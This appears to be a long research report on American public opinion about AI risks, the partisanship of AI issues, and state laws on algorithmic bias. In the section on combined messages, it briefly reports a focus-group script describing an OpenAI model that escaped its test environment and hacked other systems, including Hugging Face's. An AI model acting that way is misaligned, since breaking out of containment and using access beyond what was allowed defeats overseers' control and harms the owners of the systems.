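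The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential dangers, another about its immediate dangers and the third about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. The headlines and lead texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

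Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in Study 3.

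| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
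| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few would probably look significant by chance.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of immediate risks were also positive, whereas those ratings should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from present harms. Only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 is distinguishable from chance.

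The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. But more people answered the same question in Study 3, and the result was a small rise. Study 3 also measured opinion more thoroughly, because participants rated every statement in a category, while those in Study 2 rated only one, assigned at random. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale.

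Study 3 was large enough to limit how big an undetected effect could be. Its published estimates and unadjusted P-values imply 95 percent ranges of about −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. A large drop in concern is therefore improbable, at least among people like the participants just after they read the headlines.

Participants also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes's summary is a little more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

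These results group bias, misinformation and job loss together as immediate risks, so a rise in concern about jobs could hide a fall in concern about bias. The control group read nothing, so some of the effects might come from reading any alarming news about AI. Participants also read only five headlines, which is very little compared with years of news coverage.

A smaller experiment used longer texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinion, but they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, these readers judged AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the data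 were about seven times more probable if those views had stayed the same than if they had shifted.

That result also gives no sign of distraction, but it is a weak test. The questions about work covered whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them, but not how much readers worried about unemployment. Hou and colleagues compared the same readers before and after they read this packet, with no control group for it. The data were inconclusive even on loss of human control, which is much closer to the packet's subject.

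### Do the same people hold several worries?

If worrying about one AI danger strongly reduced worry about others, surveys should find many people who worry a lot about one danger and little about the rest. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such groups among 5,255 Americans who answered an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey that asked about six AI concerns, including biased decisions and job loss.

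All six went together. The association between worry about bias and worry about job loss was 0.327 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and the other pairs ranged up to 0.447. Rafe and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers. It produced four groups, which differed mostly in how worried people were overall:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers on the six concerns |
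|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest levels of concern |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread across the scale, often low |

No group worried about bias but not jobs, or the reverse. In another American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), answers about eight AI concerns were consistent enough to combine into a single scale, with a reliability of 0.87 out of 1. Some of this consistency may come from people rushing through the survey and ticking "very concerned" for every item.

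The Pew questions did not include extinction, so they can't show whether people who fear it also worry about bias. Hoes and Gilardi asked about both, and a statistical analysis of the answers separated existential from immediate risks. People seem to see them as different kinds of danger, even if someone who worries about one often worries about the other.

The results are much less even when surveys ask people to name their own fears. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 people chosen to resemble the American population volunteered their fears about AI. They mentioned lost job opportunities 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, bias 26 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. People can say they are very concerned about everything on a rating scale, but when asked an open question they name the one or two things they think of first.

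### Concern, priority and action

A person can stay just as worried about present harms and still give them a lower priority. Suppose someone rates bias at 7 out of 10 and extinction at 5, then reads an article that raises their rating of extinction to 8. They are still as concerned about bias, but if they write one letter to a senator, it may now be about extinction. Most of the results Hoes and Gilardi published from Zurich concern ratings. They also had people rank risks, offered them a petition for responsible AI development to sign and, in Study 2, asked about support for AI policies. But in their article they test the distraction hypothesis only on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

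When people do weigh the risk of extinction from AI against other priorities, they may be comparing it with problems outside AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined responses to the 2023 statement that called reducing this risk a global priority. In an earlier poll, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Among respondents who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up especially often.

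Campaigners have tested which AI dangers people say would move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

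This design ranks messages well because people can't call all of them compelling, but it produces only relative scores. Existential risk would still have come last if every message had made people eager to act, or if none had. The survey had no control group and did not observe anyone signing or writing anything. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what campaigners could say. For example, a single line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

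Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but they also report that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction, another theme about catastrophe, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. It is therefore doubtful that the most compelling message is also the one most likely to get people to call Congress. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations and set out to find messages that mobilize people, so they had a practical reason to want a clear winner.

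None of the six themes was algorithmic discrimination. The closest was inequality, which respondents often picked as one of the least persuasive. But that message was about wealth, so we can infer little from their reaction about how people would respond to a message about a biased hiring program.

A British trial in March 2026 gave a similar result for extinction and a different one for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the preregistered randomized trial, in which the research group Social Change Lab measured the willingness of 3,467 adults to act after reading about AI harms. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Jobs may have come first in the American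 survey partly because it had no environmental message.

Both tests cast some doubt on the distraction hypothesis. If extinction is among the least mobilizing topics a campaigner can raise, it is not obviously drawing public attention away from other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the well-publicized warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. So a present harm seems to have done more than the extinction warnings to interest people in regulation.

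### Several dangers in one message

Campaigners can also put present and future dangers in the same message, which is closer to what happens in politics. The most recent evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen.

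The message began with familiar problems, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then turned to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed rules, including government testing and a "kill switch". In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious, a consultancy, replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had recently escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risk plausible.

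Focus groups are too small and informal to measure how much of this was due to the new example. The consultants also changed other parts of the script, and they did not compare the full message with one about present harms alone. But participants had supported the proposed rules in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those rules could leave out extinction and lose little support. The message that appealed to both sides did not include discrimination in its list of present problems, so it was not a test of combining extinction with AI bias.

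### Funding and legislators' time

Experiments on the public can't settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. Committee members may worry about both superintelligence and hiring software, but a morning spent on one is not available for the other, and a foundation with a fixed budget faces a similar choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the Zurich experiments count against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

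Concern about extinction doesn't have to take time and money away from present harms, though. It can bring in donors who would never have funded research on bias, or persuade a legislature to set up an AI committee that then works on both. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, said publicly in response to Hoes and Gilardi's article that he had been wrong. He thinks the distraction hasn't happened in policy either, because the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

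## Which party voters connect with each concern

Inherited partisanship, the prediction that a bias rule will reduce Republican votes for a safety bill, assumes that voters have already sorted AI concerns by party. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this sorting mostly hasn't happened yet. Democrats and Republicans are equally worried about AI, disagree moderately about what to do, and give inconsistent answers about which party would handle it better. Most of the questions are about AI in general, so they provide much less evidence about views on bias, job loss, extinction or AI rights separately.

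### Worry and support for regulation

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, counting independents who lean toward each party, said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but Democrats have caught up. Mahoning Matters reports that 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023.

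The parties differ more on other questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked whether the government should formally review the most advanced models before companies release them widely, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

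| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Distrust AI companies | November 2025 | 78% | 58% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | June 2026 | 34% | 54% |
| Support formal review of advanced models before release | June 2026 | 76% | 64% |

The parties differ most over the AI industry and the race with other countries, and these gaps may have more to do with who is president than with any harm from AI. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) reports a wide gap between the parties in how much they trusted the United States to regulate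 AI, but people answering in March 2025 were partly judging the Trump administration.

The question about reviewing advanced models comes closest to measuring support for laws against catastrophic risk. The parties differed by 12 points, but clear majorities of both supported review. The question doesn't show why people want a review, and some may have been thinking of chatbots that harm children rather than extinction. The pattern was similar in a December 2025 Fox News poll, where eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Democrats favored caution more than Republicans did, but majorities of both chose it.

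Voters can support AI regulation without wanting development to stop. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. A safety bill could therefore do well with these voters as long as it didn't halt development.

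### Ideology in other countries

Research outside the United States gives mixed evidence on whether AI regulation naturally divides left from right. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation", on a seven-point scale. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted the answers. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive.

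Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment with proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose proposals that put safety first over those that put innovation first by a margin of 12 percentage points, and left-right ideology made no difference. Support for regulation didn't vary by occupation either, which the researchers took as a sign that worry about job displacement is widely shared.

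These results pool seven countries, so they might not show a left-right gap within one country. For example, a gap among Americans might disappear in an average that includes China and India, where "left" and "right" mean something else.

Germany is a counterexample, because support for legal requirements for AI there depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people considered the European Union's planned AI regulation appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) report this in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, based on telephone interviews from June 2023 in which 1,506 people answered yes or no to whether there should be such requirements. They used a Bayesian network, a model of which answers help predict which others.

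The difference could come from what the questions asked. People can agree that AI "requires regulation" without committing to much, but their view of a particular EU law also involves their view of the EU. Cremaschi and colleagues cite earlier research that found opinion on AI split along left-right lines, especially when regulation or labor was prominent. If that is right, the low partisanship in general polls may not last during a fight over a specific bill.

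### Which party voters trust

Polls disagree on which party Americans think would handle AI better. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026 found that voters trusted neither party to deal with it adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). In April, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters had Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 percent. The margin of error on the lead is about six points for a sample of that size, so their five-point lead could be due to chance. Independents preferred Democrats by 54 to 46 percent.

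The September polls differed on which party voters favored on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on AI, as they did on the economy and international conflicts.

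These results are easier to interpret alongside the parties' general popularity. In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats led 51 to 39 percent in voting for the House, and a party with a 12-point lead will usually poll better on most issues. Rothschild saw AI as the only bright spot for Republicans in the Times/Siena poll. So Republicans may have done modestly better on AI than on other issues, even if Democrats led outright in other polls.

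"Handling" AI is also ambiguous. A voter who wants America to beat China and a voter who wants to slow the technology down can mean opposite things by it when they name the party they trust. The question also doesn't measure which party people think of when they hear about AI, and inherited partisanship depends on that association.

### Money and messages in the 2026 midterms

Both parties had a chance to claim the issue in the congressional elections of November 2026. Democrats won control of Congress. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, helped shape key races.

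AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes a fight mostly between two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither was trying to tie its position to one party.

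Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest contest in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together they spent nearly 30 percent of all AI super PAC money on this race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Because both leading candidates supported AI safety, the result is weak evidence of whether the issue wins or loses votes.

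In the general election, party mattered more than a committee's position on AI. The table shows some of the competitive races from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI committee | Spending | Candidate it helped | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
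| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 (primary) | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 (primary) | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

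Stan puts the South Carolina figure at $4.8 million. Public First's Republican lost in Alabama just as Leading the Future's did in South Carolina, so a bad year for Republicans explains most of the results in the table without reference to AI. Committees' overall success rates are no more informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) shows that a cryptocurrency network reached its claimed win rate of about 92 percent by backing 74 favorites, all of whom won. It won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

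Some of the messages tried to link AI to a party. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, promoted AI in an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Opponents similarly tied Ocasio-Cortez to the Green New Deal. But the group spent only $81,000 on the race, which Marshall lost. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

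Pressure for safety rules came increasingly from the left. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that on October 7 the group Guardrails Action warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. The same day, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the Guardrails Alliance super PAC would oppose Democrats as well as Republicans in competitive districts.

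A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) complained that candidates were avoiding AI, a popular issue, for fear of attack ads from AI super PACs. If so, a shortage of campaign promises on AI doesn't prove that voters were uninterested.

### Data centers and the vote

Data centers, which are not one of the four concerns, were the AI issue that reached most voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposed to data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event Mills describes that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much the same way. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters objected mainly to the effect on electricity prices.

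Polls asked different questions about how much data centers and AI mattered to voters, and their results vary widely. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote. But in an October NBC poll, only 3 percent called them the country's most important issue, and the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1 percent of votes. A voter who calls data centers one of several major factors may still name the cost of living when allowed only one answer.

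There is some evidence that voters favor Democrats on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. CBS News reports that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic. That would probably have happened even if the issue had changed no votes, because large majorities opposed data centers and Democrats did well that year. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby but still voted Republican.

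Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats whose ads featured data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that Democrats ran these ads mainly in districts that were harder to win.

### Owned, contested and unclaimed concerns

AI bias is the concern voters are most likely to connect with one party, the Democrats, but the evidence is indirect. It consists of Democrats' long association with civil rights, which groups and legislators have promoted bias laws, and how Republicans reacted to racial-justice arguments in experiments on other policies. Polls about AI in general can't show whether voters also connect Democrats with concern about biased hiring algorithms.

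Neither party seems to have claimed job loss from AI as its issue, and whichever does could gain the most. When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June for the two biggest issues facing the country, 23 percent included jobs and the economy, and 4 percent included AI. Young union members in Michigan told the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo that they feared for their careers. When Mamo was asked at the Newsweek event what policymakers could offer such workers, he said there was not yet a "robust" set of answers. Ten days after the election, a Democratic group was still looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

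Donors and advocates disagree about existential risk, but voters don't connect it with either party. Majorities of both parties' voters support reviewing advanced models, and the political committees on each side fund candidates of both parties. This could change quickly. Republicans have become more favorable to AI companies than they were, relative to Democrats, and progressive groups have begun to demand safety pledges. Opinion on the Green New Deal split along party lines within four months of partisan media taking it up.

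Of the four concerns, AI sentience gives voters the fewest cues about party. Republican legislatures in Idaho and Utah banned AI personhood, which might eventually make opposition to AI rights a Republican position, but few voters are likely to know about the bans yet.

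## Bias rules in the states, from Idaho to Colorado

Polls give only indirect evidence that people connect AI bias with Democrats. Votes by state legislators, who have considered bias rules since 2019, are a more direct test. If these rules put Republicans off, a bill should lose Republican votes when its sponsor adds one and regain them when the sponsor removes it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) compares the hearings, amendments and votes on five laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. It finds that both parties accepted rules on privacy and transparency, and that votes became more partisan when debate turned to racial equity. But the bias provisions usually came with heavier duties or better-organized opponents, so it is hard to tell what turned Republicans against the bills.

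### Idaho's pretrial risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score, a computed estimate of how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Greg Chaney, a Republican member of the Idaho House, became interested in these scores after hearing news reports that they might be biased. In February 2019 he sponsored the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), which barred the state and its counties from using a scoring tool until tests had shown it to be "free of bias". A tool had to predict successfully at the same rate for protected classes, such as racial minorities, as for everyone else, and its error rates had to be balanced between the two groups.

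A court might have read that definition in a way that no useful tool could meet. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A would miss court, and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 percent of its flags are right, and it catches 80 percent of the people who would miss court. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would appear (20 percent), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5 percent). When two groups miss court at different rates, a tool that raises any false alarms can't equalize all three of these figures.

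In committee, supporters argued that the scores let racial bias into bail decisions. Representative Hartgen, an opponent, denied it. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defense attorneys, objected because he thought the existing cash bail system was the real injustice and the bill would block reform over a theoretical problem. Chaney and his allies then shifted to transparency, arguing that defendants should be able to see inside the "black box" whatever people believed about bias.

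The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then proposed the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which deleted the original text, including the bias test. The final law, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), opens the data and documents behind each tool to public inspection. It also lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated and stops companies from withholding the material as a trade secret.

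Jacobson and colleagues describe the vote as unanimous, which is true of the later votes. The Idaho Legislature's official record, *H0118aa,aaS*, shows that the House first passed the amended bill 66 to 2, with Hartgen in favor. The Senate made further changes and passed it 33 to 0, and the House accepted them 60 to 0, with ten members absent. Neither chamber voted on the version with the bias test, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have opposed it.

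There is some reason to think it would have kept a few. Phil Haunschild of the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, rated the bill favorably while the test was still in it, because the bill would open the tools to the public (Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*). The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported it as a limit on racial bias in criminal justice. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft it. Risk scores threaten those companies' business, which depends on defendants needing bail to get out.

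The test was also much stricter than a transparency requirement, since a tool that failed it would have been illegal. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* quotes Chaney as saying he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. Losing them worried people who wanted to reduce the jail population, whatever they thought about race. The amendment that dropped the test therefore removed both a divisive subject and a possible ban.

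### Illinois votes twice on hiring software

Illinois offers a closer comparison because its legislature voted twice within two years on AI in hiring. Under a 2019 law, employers that use AI to analyze applicants' video interviews must tell the applicants, explain what characteristics the software evaluates and get written consent. LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019) records votes of 101 to 3 in the House, 58 to 0 in the Senate and 115 to 0 when the bill returned to the House. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill", and the Chamber of Commerce registered its support at a hearing. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice would do nothing about racial discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software.

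In 2021, Illinois Democrats proposed an amendment covering employers that rely only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview. They would have to report the race and ethnicity of the people they considered and hired, and a state department would check the figures for racial bias. The Senate sponsor, John Connor, presented it as a measure against bias, and in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes advances* he asks why people should accept from technology what they would not accept from a human interviewer. The amendment had no fee, certification or means of enforcement, and the Republican representative Wheeler defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Other legislators considered the reporting an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

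A House committee approved the amendment 12 to 0 and placed it on the consent calendar, a list for uncontroversial bills. It then passed 112 to 5 in the House and 43 to 11 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021). Jacobson and colleagues report that a small block of Republicans voted against it in each chamber. Three House members had opposed the 2019 bill on first passage, so opposition there barely grew, but in the Senate it rose from none to eleven.

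Of the five laws, the Illinois amendment gives the best reason to think that the subject of race itself loses votes, because the new duty was so light. But the sponsors introduced race and extra work at the same time, since collecting and reporting data on applicants takes more work than telling them about the software.

### Insurance and facial recognition in Colorado

Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurers in 2021 and one on facial recognition in 2022. The insurance law covers algorithms and outside data about customers. Under rules from the state's insurance commissioner, insurers have to show that they test for unfair discrimination and report the results, and a senior executive has to vouch for the process. Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Consumer Letter in Support for SB21 169* (2021) told the governor that the groups signing it wanted to address practices that perpetuate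 "systemic racism". Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes.

Jacobson and colleagues call the result a party-line vote, which is nearly right. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the House passed the bill 41 to 23, and Democrats held 41 House seats. The Senate first passed it 21 to 14 with only 20 Democrats, so at least one Republican must have voted yes.

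The facial recognition law restricts how state and local agencies use the technology and temporarily stopped public schools from signing new contracts for it. LegiScan's *CO SB113* (2022) lists 33 Democratic and three Republican sponsors. The final votes were 28 to 7 in the Senate and 53 to 12 in the House. There were too few Democrats to produce those totals alone, so at least 8 of the 15 Republican senators and at least 12 of the 24 Republican representatives supported it. Some of them had spoken strongly against the insurance bill a year earlier.

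Racial discrimination came up in the facial recognition debate too, as one of several problems. Insurers had sent many witnesses in 2021, but only two people testified against the facial recognition bill, one from a security industry association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Six academics testified for it. An association of police chiefs, whose members use the technology, wanted to pause new purchases until there were rules.

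| Law | Main requirement | Whom it mainly binds | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019 | Open the workings of pretrial risk scores | Government and its suppliers | 33–0, 60–0 |
| Illinois 2019 | Get consent for AI analysis of interviews | Employers | 58–0, 115–0 |
| Illinois 2021 | Report applicants' race when AI alone screens them | Employers | 43–11, 112–5 |
| Colorado 2021 | Test insurers' data and models for discrimination | Insurers | 19–13, 41–23 |
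| Colorado 2022 | Limit facial recognition | Government and schools | 28–7, 53–12 |

The Senate's vote comes first in each row. Strictness alone doesn't explain the opposition. Colorado's 2022 law took the fairly strong step of temporarily halting schools' purchases of a technology, but it drew only about half as many no votes as the state's 2021 insurance law. The 2022 law mainly restricts the government, and Republicans who dislike regulating insurers may be glad to limit what the police can do. The two laws aimed most directly at discrimination also put the compliance work on private businesses.

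### Choosing the policy area

Jacobson and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to what they call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the group of committees, agencies, lobbyists and experts that regularly handles an area such as insurance or education, along with their usual ways of describing its problems. AI bills could fit many of these areas, so a sponsor can attach one to whichever area is least divided. The sponsor can do this within the same legislature, whereas the better-known tactic of venue shopping means choosing among institutions, for example by taking a dispute to court because the legislature is hostile.

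In Idaho, an ACLU representative told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Medicaid decisions the state had made with the help of an algorithm. This interested some who had opposed the bill on risk scores, and it helped turn a dispute about criminal justice into one about government use of technology. In Colorado, the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made the debate less like the usual partisan argument over crime. The researchers read both as deliberate strategy, but people in the hearings could also have been repeating whatever arguments seemed to be working.

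Bias rules are unusually hard to move in this way. A sponsor can present notice to job applicants as a privacy measure, but will struggle to keep racial equity out of a bill that requires employers to report race. The sponsor can win the votes by dropping that requirement, as Chaney did, but this gives up part of the goal.

Agreement on the milder version may not last either. Jacobson and colleagues call it a "pseudo-consensus", because a Republican may support a notice rule as the least burdensome option while a Democrat supports it as a first step toward a stricter one. They expect both parties to find agreement harder as AI companies lobby more skillfully. All their cases come from bills that passed, so they would have missed any bill that failed because of a bias provision.

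### What 129 legislators said

The same researchers invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Only 129 offices (about 2 percent) responded, from 44 states. Of those offices, 65 percent were Republican, compared with 54 percent of all legislators.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
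| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits when police use AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |

Legislators from both parties worried about AI in general, but they differed over how strictly to regulate it. That supports the idea that stricter requirements reduce Republican support even when nobody mentions race. Forty-five percent of respondents would support requiring companies to assess the risks of some AI products, and the researchers found no party difference on this.

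A finding of "no difference" means little with so few respondents. About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, and even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 18 percentage points. The gaps of 29 and 33 points on regulation and policing are too large to be sampling error. But the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI, and some may have been staff.

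### Colorado's broad law

In May 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), mostly with Democratic votes. It was the first broad state law on AI bias and covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law required developers, which make the systems, and deployers, which use them on people, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If a company followed the steps listed in the law, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

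According to HR Dive (2024), deployers had to set up a risk management program and assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any modification. They also had to notify consumers and publish a statement of which systems they used.

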